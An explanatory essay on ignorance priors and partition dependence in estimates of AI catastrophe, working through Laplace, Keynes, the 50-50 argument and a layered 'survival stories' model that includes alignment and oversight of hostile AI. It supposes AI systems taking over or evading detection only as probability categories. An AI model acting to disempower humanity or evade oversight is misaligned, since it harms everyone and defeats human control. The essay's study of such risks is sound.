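# Ignorance priors and partition dependence in estimates of AI catastrophe

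## What is an ignorance prior?

An ignorance prior is a probability that someone assigns to an outcome before they have any evidence about it, chosen to favour no possibility over another. The usual method is to list the possibilities and give each the same probability, such as a half each if there are two or a third each if there are three. Mathematicians used such priors in the eighteenth century, critics were attacking them by the middle of the nineteenth, and they are still disputed.

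Many people now want to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, in which artificial intelligence either drives humanity extinct or permanently takes away its control over its own future. A person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). No such catastrophe has ever happened, and someone who doesn't know what to think may start at 50% because that takes neither side. That figure comes from dividing the probability equally between two possibilities, catastrophe and no catastrophe. With a longer list of possibilities, an equal division can give a different figure.

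### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the credence someone holds before considering a given body of evidence, and updating is revising that credence in light of the evidence.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had an example small enough to do in the head. It comes from Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which appeared in French in 1814 and in English in 1902. There are three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls, the other two hold only white ones, and the player has no idea which is which. How likely is it that a ball from urn C will be black? With nothing to choose between the urns, the player's prior is 1/3. Now the player learns that urn A holds only white balls. The rule for updating is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is

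P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Take H to be "C is the black urn" and E to be "A holds only white balls". The prior P(H) is 1/3. If C is the black urn then A must be white, so P(E | H) is 1. And A is white in two of the three possible arrangements, so P(E) is 2/3. The new credence is 1/3 divided by 2/3, which is 1/2. If the player then learns that B is white as well, it goes to 1.

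Bayes' rule needs a prior, and the axioms of probability don't supply one. They require that probabilities never fall below zero and that those of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, this is enough to compute new probabilities from old ones, but it puts almost no constraint on the starting probabilities. Two people who start with credences of 0.9 and 0.001 in AI catastrophe can both obey every axiom, update correctly, and still disagree for a long time. This gap is usually called the problem of the priors, the name also used in the encyclopedia's separate entry, *Bayesian Epistemology*.

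### The principle of indifference

The oldest proposal for filling the gap starts from a partition, which is a list of outcomes exactly one of which must happen. For one throw of a die, "even" and "odd" form a partition, and so do the six faces. The six faces are a refinement of the even-odd partition because they split its two outcomes into smaller ones.

The principle of indifference is a rule for turning a partition into credences. If the partition has n outcomes and no evidence tells them apart, each one gets a credence of

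1/n

and an event that takes in k of those outcomes gets k/n. An even number covers three faces out of six, so it gets 3/6, which agrees with the 1/2 from the shorter list. The two lists agree only because the faces divide equally between even and odd. Partition the same throw into "six" and "not six", apply the rule without thinking, and a six comes out at 1/2. Anybody can see that this is wrong, but they can see it because they already know something about dice.

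The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) credits the rule itself to James Bernoulli and reports that it was usually called the "Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason", a name Keynes thought clumsy. Laplace had made the idea famous by building it into the definition of probability. In Laplace's definition, one reduces the events in question to a number of "equally possible" cases, meaning cases whose existence "we may be equally undecided about", and divides the number of favourable cases by the number of all cases to get the probability.

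That definition is circular if being equally undecided about several cases just means giving them equal probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what else it could mean. Keynes avoids the phrase "equally undecided" by saying that if there is no known reason for asserting one alternative rather than another, the alternatives are equally probable relative to that state of knowledge.

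But Keynes stated the rule in order to criticise it. He warned that in this form it leads to contradictions, and he complained that the words "no known reason" conceal a good deal of judgment. Somebody drawing a ball from an urn of black and white balls will usually treat colour as no reason to expect one ball rather than another. But if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and the person is drawing with a magnet, colour matters very much. So before applying the principle, people must decide which of the known differences between the outcomes are irrelevant, and the principle doesn't help them do that. Keynes's tightened version requires the evidence to be symmetrical, so that any relevant information one has about one alternative is matched by information about the others.

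### Known symmetry and mere ignorance

Someone who faces an unknown process with six possible results may use the formula 1/n and give each result a probability of 1/6, only because they have no reason to choose other numbers. That assignment is an ignorance prior. Someone who has examined a die and found a uniform cube, with nothing to favour any face, also gives each face 1/6, but the die's physical properties give them a positive reason to do so.

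Laplace drew this distinction more than thirty years before the *Essay*, in *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, printed in 1781. He compares a toss of a homogeneous coin with two similar faces to a game between two players, A and B, whose skills nobody knows. Heads and a win for A each have a probability of 1/2. Laplace calls the coin's probability "absolute", while the probability that A wins holds only relative to what we know. He goes on to show that treating the two alike leads to mistakes.

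The mistakes appear once there is more than one game. Say that the stronger player wins each game with probability (1+α)/2 and the weaker with probability (1−α)/2, where α measures the gap in skill, and that A is as likely to be the one as the other. Then the probability that A wins the first n games is

P = [(1+α)ⁿ + (1−α)ⁿ] / 2ⁿ⁺¹

Suppose α is 1/2, so that the stronger player wins three games in four. The formula gives A a probability of 1/2 of winning a single game, the same as the coin's probability of landing heads. But it gives A about a 12% chance of winning five games in a row, whereas the chance of five heads in a row is about 3%. Evidence also affects the two probabilities differently. If A wins the first game, A is more likely to be the stronger player, so the probability that A wins the second rises from 1/2 to 5/8, whereas the probability of heads on a coin known to be fair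 stays at 1/2 after a first head.

So evidence should shift an ignorance prior more easily than a prior based on a known symmetry, and an estimate of 50% alone doesn't show which kind of prior a person has.

A known symmetry can also settle which list of cases to use, which ignorance cannot do. The *Essay* recalls that d'Alembert, an older French mathematician, counted three cases when working out the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin: heads on the first toss (which makes the second unnecessary), tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, which would make the answer 2/3. Laplace counted four cases, by including the second toss even after a head, and got 3/4. He could explain why d'Alembert's cases should not get equal shares, because heads on the first toss has a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each. That explanation depends entirely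 on the similarity of the coin's two faces, without which there would be no way to choose between the two lists and their different answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone has no evidence at all outside artificial examples. Even with a coin, people draw on their own experience and some knowledge of physics, and that experience is presumably why they leave "lands on its edge" off the list of outcomes. There is also a great deal of evidence about AI, so an ignorance prior about AI catastrophe is an idealisation. It is the number a person would start from before weighing what they know, or fall back on when they cannot tell whether the evidence makes catastrophe more or less likely.

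### Why AI catastrophe calls for a starting number

Estimating most risks doesn't require an ignorance prior. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Laplace called this method *a posteriori*, which means repeating a trial many times and seeing how often the event occurs. For human extinction, however, the count is necessarily zero as long as anyone is alive to make it.

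Asking experts doesn't produce a single number either, because they disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Without the most extreme tenth of answers, the range was still 0% to 70%.

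Kauk then asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. More plausibly, they average what people have already written, so the median should not be taken as the neutral number that the researchers failed to find.

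One response is to refuse to give a number at all. The head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. This seems right as a warning against mistaking p(doom) for a measurement. But a credence is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency, and people who have to make decisions will act on their degrees of belief whether or not they write them down.

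In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits he doesn't know how worried to be, which is partly why he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute. He supports such work by calculating that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The probability can only fall by that much if it is at least 0.1% to begin with, so anyone persuaded by the argument has already accepted a rough prior, or at least a lower bound on one.

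### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe also often refer to different events. Gowers and Shendruk both mean only extinction. The survey of AI researchers adds permanent and severe disempowerment, which includes a future in which everybody survives but humans never again have a say in what happens to them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for milder harm, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and from which humanity can eventually recover. They call unrecoverable cases "existential" and include among them a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

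These differences can outweigh any disagreement about AI itself. In ordinary speech, "AI disaster" covers events that experts consider far from equally likely. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about harms of very different sizes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% probability that some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

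The definitions also differ in the kind of outcome they cover, not just its severity. If AI killed a fifth of humanity in a year and the survivors rebuilt, that would be a catastrophe under the panel's 10% threshold, but not under the researchers' survey question or Gowers's definition. If nobody died but humans permanently lost control, that would be a catastrophe only under the survey question.

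When someone reasons from ignorance, their definition of doom tends to determine which possibilities they list. A person who thinks of doom as extinction will naturally divide the future into "extinction" and "no extinction", and the principle of indifference then gives extinction a probability of 1/2. A person who has the survey question in mind may list extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, and the same principle gives extinction 1/3. The longer list is a refinement of the shorter one that splits "no extinction" in two, and neither person knows anything about AI that the other doesn't. This is partition dependence, where the probability of an event changes because someone has divided the same possibilities differently. Laplace could answer d'Alembert by pointing to the two faces of the coin, but neither of these people has an obvious comparable fact to justify their list.

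## If nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, is the chance fifty-fifty?

The shortest possible list of outcomes has two entries, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and a familiar argument goes straight from that list to a p(doom) of 50%. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

1. Either AI will cause a catastrophe or it won't.
2. Nobody has any evidence that favours one of these outcomes over the other.
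3. When no evidence favours either of two outcomes, each should get a credence of 1/2.

If all three premises are true, the credence in AI catastrophe should be 1/2. Premise 3 is the principle of indifference applied to two possibilities. In conversation, people often state only premise 1 and leave the listener to infer the others, which can make it hard to tell whether they are joking.

### The argument in use

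In 2008 Walter Wagner, an American high-school science teacher, went to a federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, from starting up. *The Daily Show does CERN* (Banks, 2009) reports that, in an interview broadcast on the satirical programme *The Daily Show* in April 2009, Wagner put the chance of the machine destroying the world at one in two because "it's going to either happen or it's going to not happen". He seems to have been serious. The interviewer, the comedian John Oliver, wasn't sure that probability worked like that. At the end of the segment, Oliver applied the same reasoning to another case, suggesting that if the two men were the last people on Earth, they should try to breed because they would have a 50% chance of success.

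In *Mathematical Illiteracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) said this might be the stupidest risk assessment ever made. Several readers of the post disagreed. One argued that 50-50 is a logical estimate for someone who knows nothing, but that it has no practical use because a number based on complete ignorance can't help anybody decide what to do.

People also make this argument about nuclear war. Rob Wiblin, of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes people online who insist that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an unprecedented event, and that the chance of total nuclear war in the next hundred years is therefore 50/50.

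In 2026, commenters were discussing a post that criticised the inference from "most possible AI goals are hostile to humans" to "catastrophe is likely". One of them wrote that superintelligence "either kills us or it doesn't". The commenter concluded only that people can bet on the outcome and so must have some odds in mind, not that the chance was 50%. But the commenter described other people as starting from fifty-fifty, then moving to 95% safe because of better training methods, and to 99% safe once monitoring and other precautions are in place. The starting point matters a great deal in such reasoning, because evidence strong enough to raise a 50% chance of safety to 99% would raise a 1% chance only to 50%.

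### What the two-way split leaves out

Premise 1 is true, but it is equally true of winning the lottery. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that two possibilities with unknown probabilities don't necessarily have equal probabilities. The argument depends on premises 2 and 3 to get from unknown probabilities to equal ones.

There is something to be said for premise 3. In *The Daily Show on probability theory* (2009), a physicist explains that 50-50 is the "maximum entropy" assignment for two outcomes. Entropy here measures how uncertain a probability leaves someone. For an event with probability p it is

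H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which reaches its highest value, 1, when p is 1/2. At 10% it falls to 0.47 and at 1% to 0.08. So a person who answers "1%" is, in this sense, claiming to know far more than a person who answers "50%", and needs to have got that knowledge from somewhere.

The physicist still thinks Wagner was wrong, because premise 2 is false for the collider. Cosmic rays have always struck the atmosphere at energies similar to the collider's without destroying the Earth. John Ellis, the CERN theorist who appeared in the same programme, put the chance of disaster at zero, according to ATLAS e-News' *Comedy news show takes on the LHC* (2009).

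We have no comparable evidence for AI, since superhuman AI systems haven't existed in nature for billions of years without causing harm. Premise 2 is false here too, but the evidence is harder to use because people disagree about which way it points.

### Fifty per cent by when?

Even if premise 2 were true, premise 3 would cause trouble as soon as somebody asked more than one question. Will AI cause a catastrophe by the end of 2050? Will it cause one by the end of 2100? A person who knows nothing seems to owe both questions the same answer, 50%. But a catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so

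P(by 2100) = P(by 2050) + P(from 2051 to 2100)

and if the probabilities for the two deadlines are both 1/2, the probability for the years in between must be zero. Somebody who professes to know nothing about AI has become certain that the second half of the century will be free of AI catastrophe. If they also say 50% for "by the end of next week", the whole risk has to fall within the next few days.

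Wiblin tests the nuclear argument similarly by asking about the chance of war in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and at any time in those two hundred years. Wiblin writes that anyone who answers 50% to all three has contradicted themselves. This is slightly too strong, because the answers could be consistent if war were bound to come either in both centuries or in neither, though nobody ignorant could know that. This exception can't apply to extinction, which can happen only once, so 50% for each century adds up to 100% for the two.

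Asking about one year at a time makes the problem worse. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% in every year that humanity reaches, the chance of getting through ten years is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance of catastrophe within the decade is 99.9%. Asking about one month at a time gives the same 99.9% within ten months.

A cautious person might answer only one of these questions and work out the rest from it. The table shows the results, assuming the yearly risk is constant from the start of 2027.

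| Question answered "50%" | Yearly risk | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by end of 2030? | 15.9% | 50% | 98.4% | over 99.9% |
| Catastrophe by end of 2050? | 2.8% | 10.9% | 50% | 88.2% |
| Catastrophe by end of 2100? | 0.9% | 3.7% | 20.1% | 50% |

If a person gives a 50% chance to catastrophe by the first deadline they hear, and assumes the risk is constant over time, their chance of catastrophe by 2050 can be anywhere from about 20% to 98%, depending only on that deadline. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, but estimating how it changes requires some knowledge of AI.

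A defender of the argument could avoid the contradiction by assigning 50% only to the question of whether AI will *ever* cause a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe by any particular date must then be 50% or less. But ignorance is no more a reason to assign 50% to that question than to the one about this century. The answer is also of limited use to a government that wants to know about the next ten years.

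### Cowen's uncertainty and Alexander's reply

If ignorance doesn't justify 50%, perhaps it justifies a much lower number. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) comes close to saying so in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Nobody foresaw at the start what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about the future makes people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe destruction than how the parts of a changed world would fit together. He therefore considers existential risk a distant possibility like all the others, which shouldn't impress anybody very much. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, took the essay to be aimed at people who make broad judgments about whether AI will turn out good or bad,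 and Cowen does accuse both optimists and pessimists of finding ways to cope.

Cowen's essay first appeared on the blog Marginal Revolution (MR). Scott Alexander answered it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth, we would have no idea what to expect, but nobody would find that reassuring.

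Alexander considers three ways to turn Cowen's remarks into a better argument. The first is that things that kill all of humanity are so rare that AI probably won't, but that depends on which past events count as similar to AI. The second is that if extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, it has a 1% chance. The same reasoning would make the starship 99% safe, and even safer if someone listed more harmless things the aliens might want. The third is that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero, as when doctors dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people because no study had yet shown it.

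Every specific scenario can be unlikely without catastrophe being unlikely, because catastrophe covers many scenarios. If there are a hundred possible futures with a 1% chance each, and forty of them end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 40%.

Still, Cowen never quite says that it'll be fine. He supports work on making AI safe, and he argues for going ahead mainly on the grounds that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, which leaves no safe option. The charge of fallacy doesn't apply to that argument, which is about what to do under uncertainty, but it does apply to his dismissal of existential risk as one distant possibility among others.

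### Are bloxors greeblic?

In the same reply, Alexander says that a person who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% chance. For example, someone who has never met the words should say there is a 50% chance that bloxors are greeblic. Anyone who gives a different number has to argue for it on grounds other than uncertainty. The rule is an argument against treating ignorance as a reason for a low estimate. Alexander gave a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and wasn't using the rule to estimate p(doom).

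Critics doubted that the rule works even for bloxors. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a thread on the forum The Motte, one commenter thought that a string of undefined words doesn't express anything that could be true or false, and so has no probability. Another pointed out that if each of a hundred bloxors has an independent 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that 70 or more of them are is about 0.004%, which is a very confident estimate to reach from ignorance. A third replied that the bloxors needn't be independent. If every number of greeblic bloxors from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance, but the chance of 70 or more rises to 31%. Giving each bloxor a 50% chance therefore doesn't determine how many are likely to be greeblic.

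According to the thread, Alexander answered such objections by saying that people should be neutral only about elementary statements, not about compound ones such as "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". But someone who doesn't understand the words can't tell which statements are elementary.

People do understand the words "AI catastrophe", and they can see that the idea has parts. It includes extinction and permanent disempowerment without extinction, and giving each a 50% chance makes catastrophe certain. It also requires that somebody build a capable enough system and that attempts to control it fail. Giving each of these a 50% chance, and treating them as independent, limits the chance of catastrophe to 25%.

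Alexander accepts that the bloxor answer doesn't carry over to AI. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, argues that zero knowledge about whether AI can destroy the world would mean 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know quite a lot. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, that the world has lasted for eons, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Alexander's own estimate in that post is 20% by 2100.

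### Can a bet force a number?

The quip is most defensible as a claim that people should give some odds, even if not 50%. The commenter in the 2026 discussion imagined a separate reality where the fate of AI doesn't affect us, though we find out what happened. There, someone offers a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Nearly everybody would take it, and anyone who does must have some idea of the odds.

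That is right, but we learn very little about someone's credence from the bet. It is worth taking at any probability of extinction below about 99.999999999%, so people who put the probability at 1%, 50% or 99% would all accept. To learn more, we have to vary the terms. For example, a ticket could pay $100 if AI kills everyone in that separate reality. Someone whose credence is exactly 50% will buy it for anything under $50 and sell it for anything over $50.

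The post's author replied that this wasn't how they would behave. They would be reluctant to bet near even odds, and more willing as the odds moved further from even. Such a person might buy the ticket below $30, sell it above $70 and refuse to trade in between, as if they held a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The author offered this tentatively and wasn't sure they endorsed it. If this is reasonable, people who refuse to name a number still have opinions about odds, but those opinions need not reduce to a single number, let alone 50%.

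A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) gets round this by paying first. Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Leaving interest aside, Colburn breaks even in expectation if the chance of the world ending by then is 50%. But that holds only if money is as useful to Colburn before the deadline as it would be after it. People may also accept a $250 bet for fun.

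Cowen has tried to infer people's beliefs from the stock market instead. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) suggests that people who worry about AI should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out when prices fall. Few of them do, and Cowen suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad. Cowen quotes the writer Tom Chivers, who said that AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone, which would make the winnings worthless. Cowen answers that many bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which investors could cash in before the end. That may be true, but then a failure to buy puts is evidence about whether people expect a crash they could profit from, and someone could think catastrophe quite likely without expecting such a crash.

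### What people mean by 50%

A person who says 50% may be reporting an ignorance prior, may have studied the evidence and found that it balances, or may mean "I don't know". Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to describe how much the speaker knows. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in either direction, and for an unknown process whose results a stranger has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails.

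For a single bet, a 50% estimate may be all one needs. But new information moves a 50% that comes from ignorance more easily than one that comes from knowing a coin is fair, as with Laplace's players of unknown skill. A commenter on the post *On Having No Clue* points out that we would believe a friend who told us that bloxors are greeblic, but not one who claimed to know how a fair coin will land.

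Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every possible bias is equally likely at the start. For someone who has seen no tosses, the probability of heads is 50%, and a single head raises it to 67%. For someone who has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, the probability is also 50%, but one more head raises it only to 50.5%. A commenter in the Motte thread observes that this difference in response matters whenever people can wait and collect more evidence before they decide.

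A 50% estimate can also come from being unsure which of two confident theories is true. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* separates uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about what will happen given that state. Suppose someone thinks AI is either easy to control, with a 5% chance of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 95% chance, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall credence in catastrophe is 50%, although they think the chance is far from 50% in either case. Good evidence about how hard AI is to control would change their estimate a lot.

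When 50% just means "I don't know", it isn't a credence. One way to check is to ask the same question about different dates. A person who says 50% for next week, for 2050 and for 2100 is probably declining to answer, and pollsters who record the number as an estimate will misunderstand them.

### Public estimates near 50%

Some well-known estimates are close to 50%, but the people who gave them mostly don't seem to be reasoning that "it happens or it doesn't." On November 26, 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, published a warning to family and friends. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Jurkovic as putting the probability that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 close to that of a coin toss, unless developers deliberately slow down. The headline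 of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits that condition. Jurkovic also gave a 5 to 20% chance of disaster by the end of 2027. Someone reasoning that "it happens or it doesn't" would have said 50% for both dates, but Jurkovic's estimate is higher for the later one. The two estimates are also consistent with each other, since a constant yearly risk that reaches 50% by the end of 2030 gives about 16% by the end of 2027.

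Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, said in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance that humanity will somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Newspapers reported this as the chance of "doom", but it was the broadest of several estimates. Christiano put extinction and an AI takeover at about 20% each, with some overlap.

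Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said that year that the risk was really above 50%, but that 10 to 20% was more plausible after allowing for other people's opinions. This adjustment suggests that his higher figure reflected a view of his own rather than ignorance. However, TechSpot reports that he has also called the 10 to 20% figure "just a wild guess".

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI safety institute, comes closest to using 50% to express uncertainty. He gave that number in October 2026 as a matter of personal uncertainty, assuming somebody builds superintelligence. Anyone who adopts it still has to estimate how likely that is. If they choose 80%, superintelligence would contribute 40 percentage points to their p(doom).

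## How much does the estimate change when the outcomes are listed differently?

Irving's 50% applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, so an overall estimate depends on two questions, whether anyone will build it and whether it will then cause a catastrophe. Answering 50% to both gives 25%, as before, and adding more questions changes the figure again. In 2025 three philosophers published a calculation with four questions, and their critics soon got different numbers by dividing up the possible outcomes differently.

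### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They describe two ways for each premise to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
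- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They define destruction as any of three outcomes within the next few thousand years: extinction, near-extinction, or a loss of autonomy so severe that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political power but let people run their private lives, though many would count that as permanent disempowerment.

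They treat the four survival stories as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another. Each slice has holes, and doom gets through only if it finds a hole in every slice. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of the four layers, the probability of doom is

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Each factor is the probability that a layer fails, given that all the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias, and stopping at the first heads. Humanity is doomed only if all four land tails.

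The formula is correct whether or not the layers are independent, because the conditional probabilities take care of any connection between them. The hard part is choosing the four numbers. Cappelen and colleagues try out several imaginary people, whose chances of success for each layer (given that the earlier ones fail) are as follows:

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
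|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Multiplying makes disagreements grow. The strong optimist is nine times as hopeful as the pessimist about each layer, and their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. (The paper has this as the difference in their chances of survival, but that is a slip. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

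The number of layers also changes the estimate, as another slip in the paper shows. Cappelen and colleagues describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, and they put the resulting probability of doom between 24% and 81%. But four layers that each fail 75% of the time give a probability of 32%, and it takes a fifth such layer to lower it to 24%.

### What does 50% per layer assume?

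Cappelen and colleagues call a 50% chance per layer moderate optimism, and they don't recommend it to people who know nothing. But Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, suggests that a person with no information about any of the layers might think it rational to give each one a 50% chance. For that person, the resulting 6.25% is an ignorance prior.

The chain sorts the future into five outcomes, one for each of the four layers that might be the first to succeed and one for doom. If each layer has a 50% chance of succeeding when the earlier ones fail, the outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and 6.25%. In the first two, AI does not become extremely powerful at any time in the next few thousand years. Someone who chose 50% out of ignorance is therefore 75% sure that it won't, which is a strong opinion about technology and politics.

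The principle of indifference could also be applied directly to the five outcomes. Each then gets 1/5, so the probability of doom is 20%. The outcomes and the evidence are the same as before, but the probability of doom is more than three times as high. The first calculation treats each layer as equally likely to hold or fail if the earlier ones fail, while the second treats all five outcomes as equally likely. These assumptions are incompatible, because the outcomes are equally likely only if the chance of holding is 1/5 for technical plateau, then 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 for the remaining layers.

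The way outcomes are listed also affects the paper's main conclusion, that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Cappelen and colleagues argue that someone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep doom under 5%. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good challenge to anyone who is relaxed about AI but hasn't thought about why. However, the confidence required in each layer depends on the number of layers. If the layers are equally reliable, bringing doom down to 5% requires each to have about a 53% chance of success when there are four, but only about 31% when there are eight.

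### Splitting oversight

Grossi's first refinement is to ask what oversight would consist of. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably need AI to control it, and that works only if the AI doing the controlling is aligned. So Grossi divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. Supposing that both plateaus have failed, the calculation goes like this:

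1. Oversight as a whole has a 50% chance of success.
2. Nothing favours either kind of method, so each gets half of that, or 25%.
3. If alignment fails, the methods that rely on aligned AI fail too, so their 25% disappears.
4. That leaves 25% for the other methods, so oversight fails with probability 75%.

The new probability of doom is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of half.

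Step 4 depends on Grossi's unstated assumption that methods without aligned AI are independent of alignment. The calculation therefore gives them the same 25% chance when alignment fails as they had overall. But Grossi also identifies them with what Cappelen and colleagues call oversight, which by definition can't happen together with alignment. Their whole 25% then falls within the half of cases where alignment fails, so their chance in those cases is 0.25/0.5, or 50%, and the probability of doom returns to 6.25%.

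The figures are also inconsistent. Grossi says that alignment would guarantee oversight through aligned AI, and that this kind of oversight is impossible without alignment. The oversight should therefore have the same 50% chance as alignment, but in step 2 its chance is 25%.

The second refinement adds methods of oversight that rely on a ban, since banning powerful AI is a crude way to control it. The 50% chance that oversight succeeds is now split equally among three parts. If the ban and alignment both fail, so do two of these parts, so oversight succeeds with probability 0.5/3 and fails with probability 5/6, which raises the probability of doom to 10.4%. Splitting oversight into ever more parts, all but one of which depend on earlier layers, would bring the probability of doom closer to 12.5%, the figure with no oversight layer. But this also assumes independence. If the remaining methods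 can succeed only when both the ban and alignment have failed, the same three-way split lowers the probability of doom to about 4.2%.

Grossi is surely right that a failure of alignment makes oversight less likely. But Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely oversight is *given* that alignment has failed, so a person who answers 50% should already have excluded any help from aligned AI. Anyone who forgot to should lower their answer, but they would be doing so because of a fact about how people would control powerful AI, which a truly ignorant person would not know.

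### The survival story nobody has thought of

Humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few odd cases, such as God or aliens intervening, rogue systems failing repeatedly by luck, and humans merging with their machines. They mostly treat these as extreme forms of alignment or oversight. They add that one could include an option for "other survival stories", but leave that to the reader. Such an option is a catch-all, an outcome that covers anything not on the list.

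In Grossi's example, a person who knows nothing about the catch-all might give it a 50% chance of success, like the other layers, which halves the probability of doom to 3.125%. If they then learn that the catch-all contains four separate survival stories and give each of those 50%, there are eight layers in total, and the probability of doom falls to (1/2)⁸, or 0.39%.

Another method is to keep the catch-all's chance of success at 50% and divide that among the four new stories. Each story would then have about a 16% chance of success if the earlier ones fail, and doom would stay at 3.125%. Someone who has just learned of the four stories has no evidence for one method over the other, though the resulting estimates of doom differ by a factor of eight.

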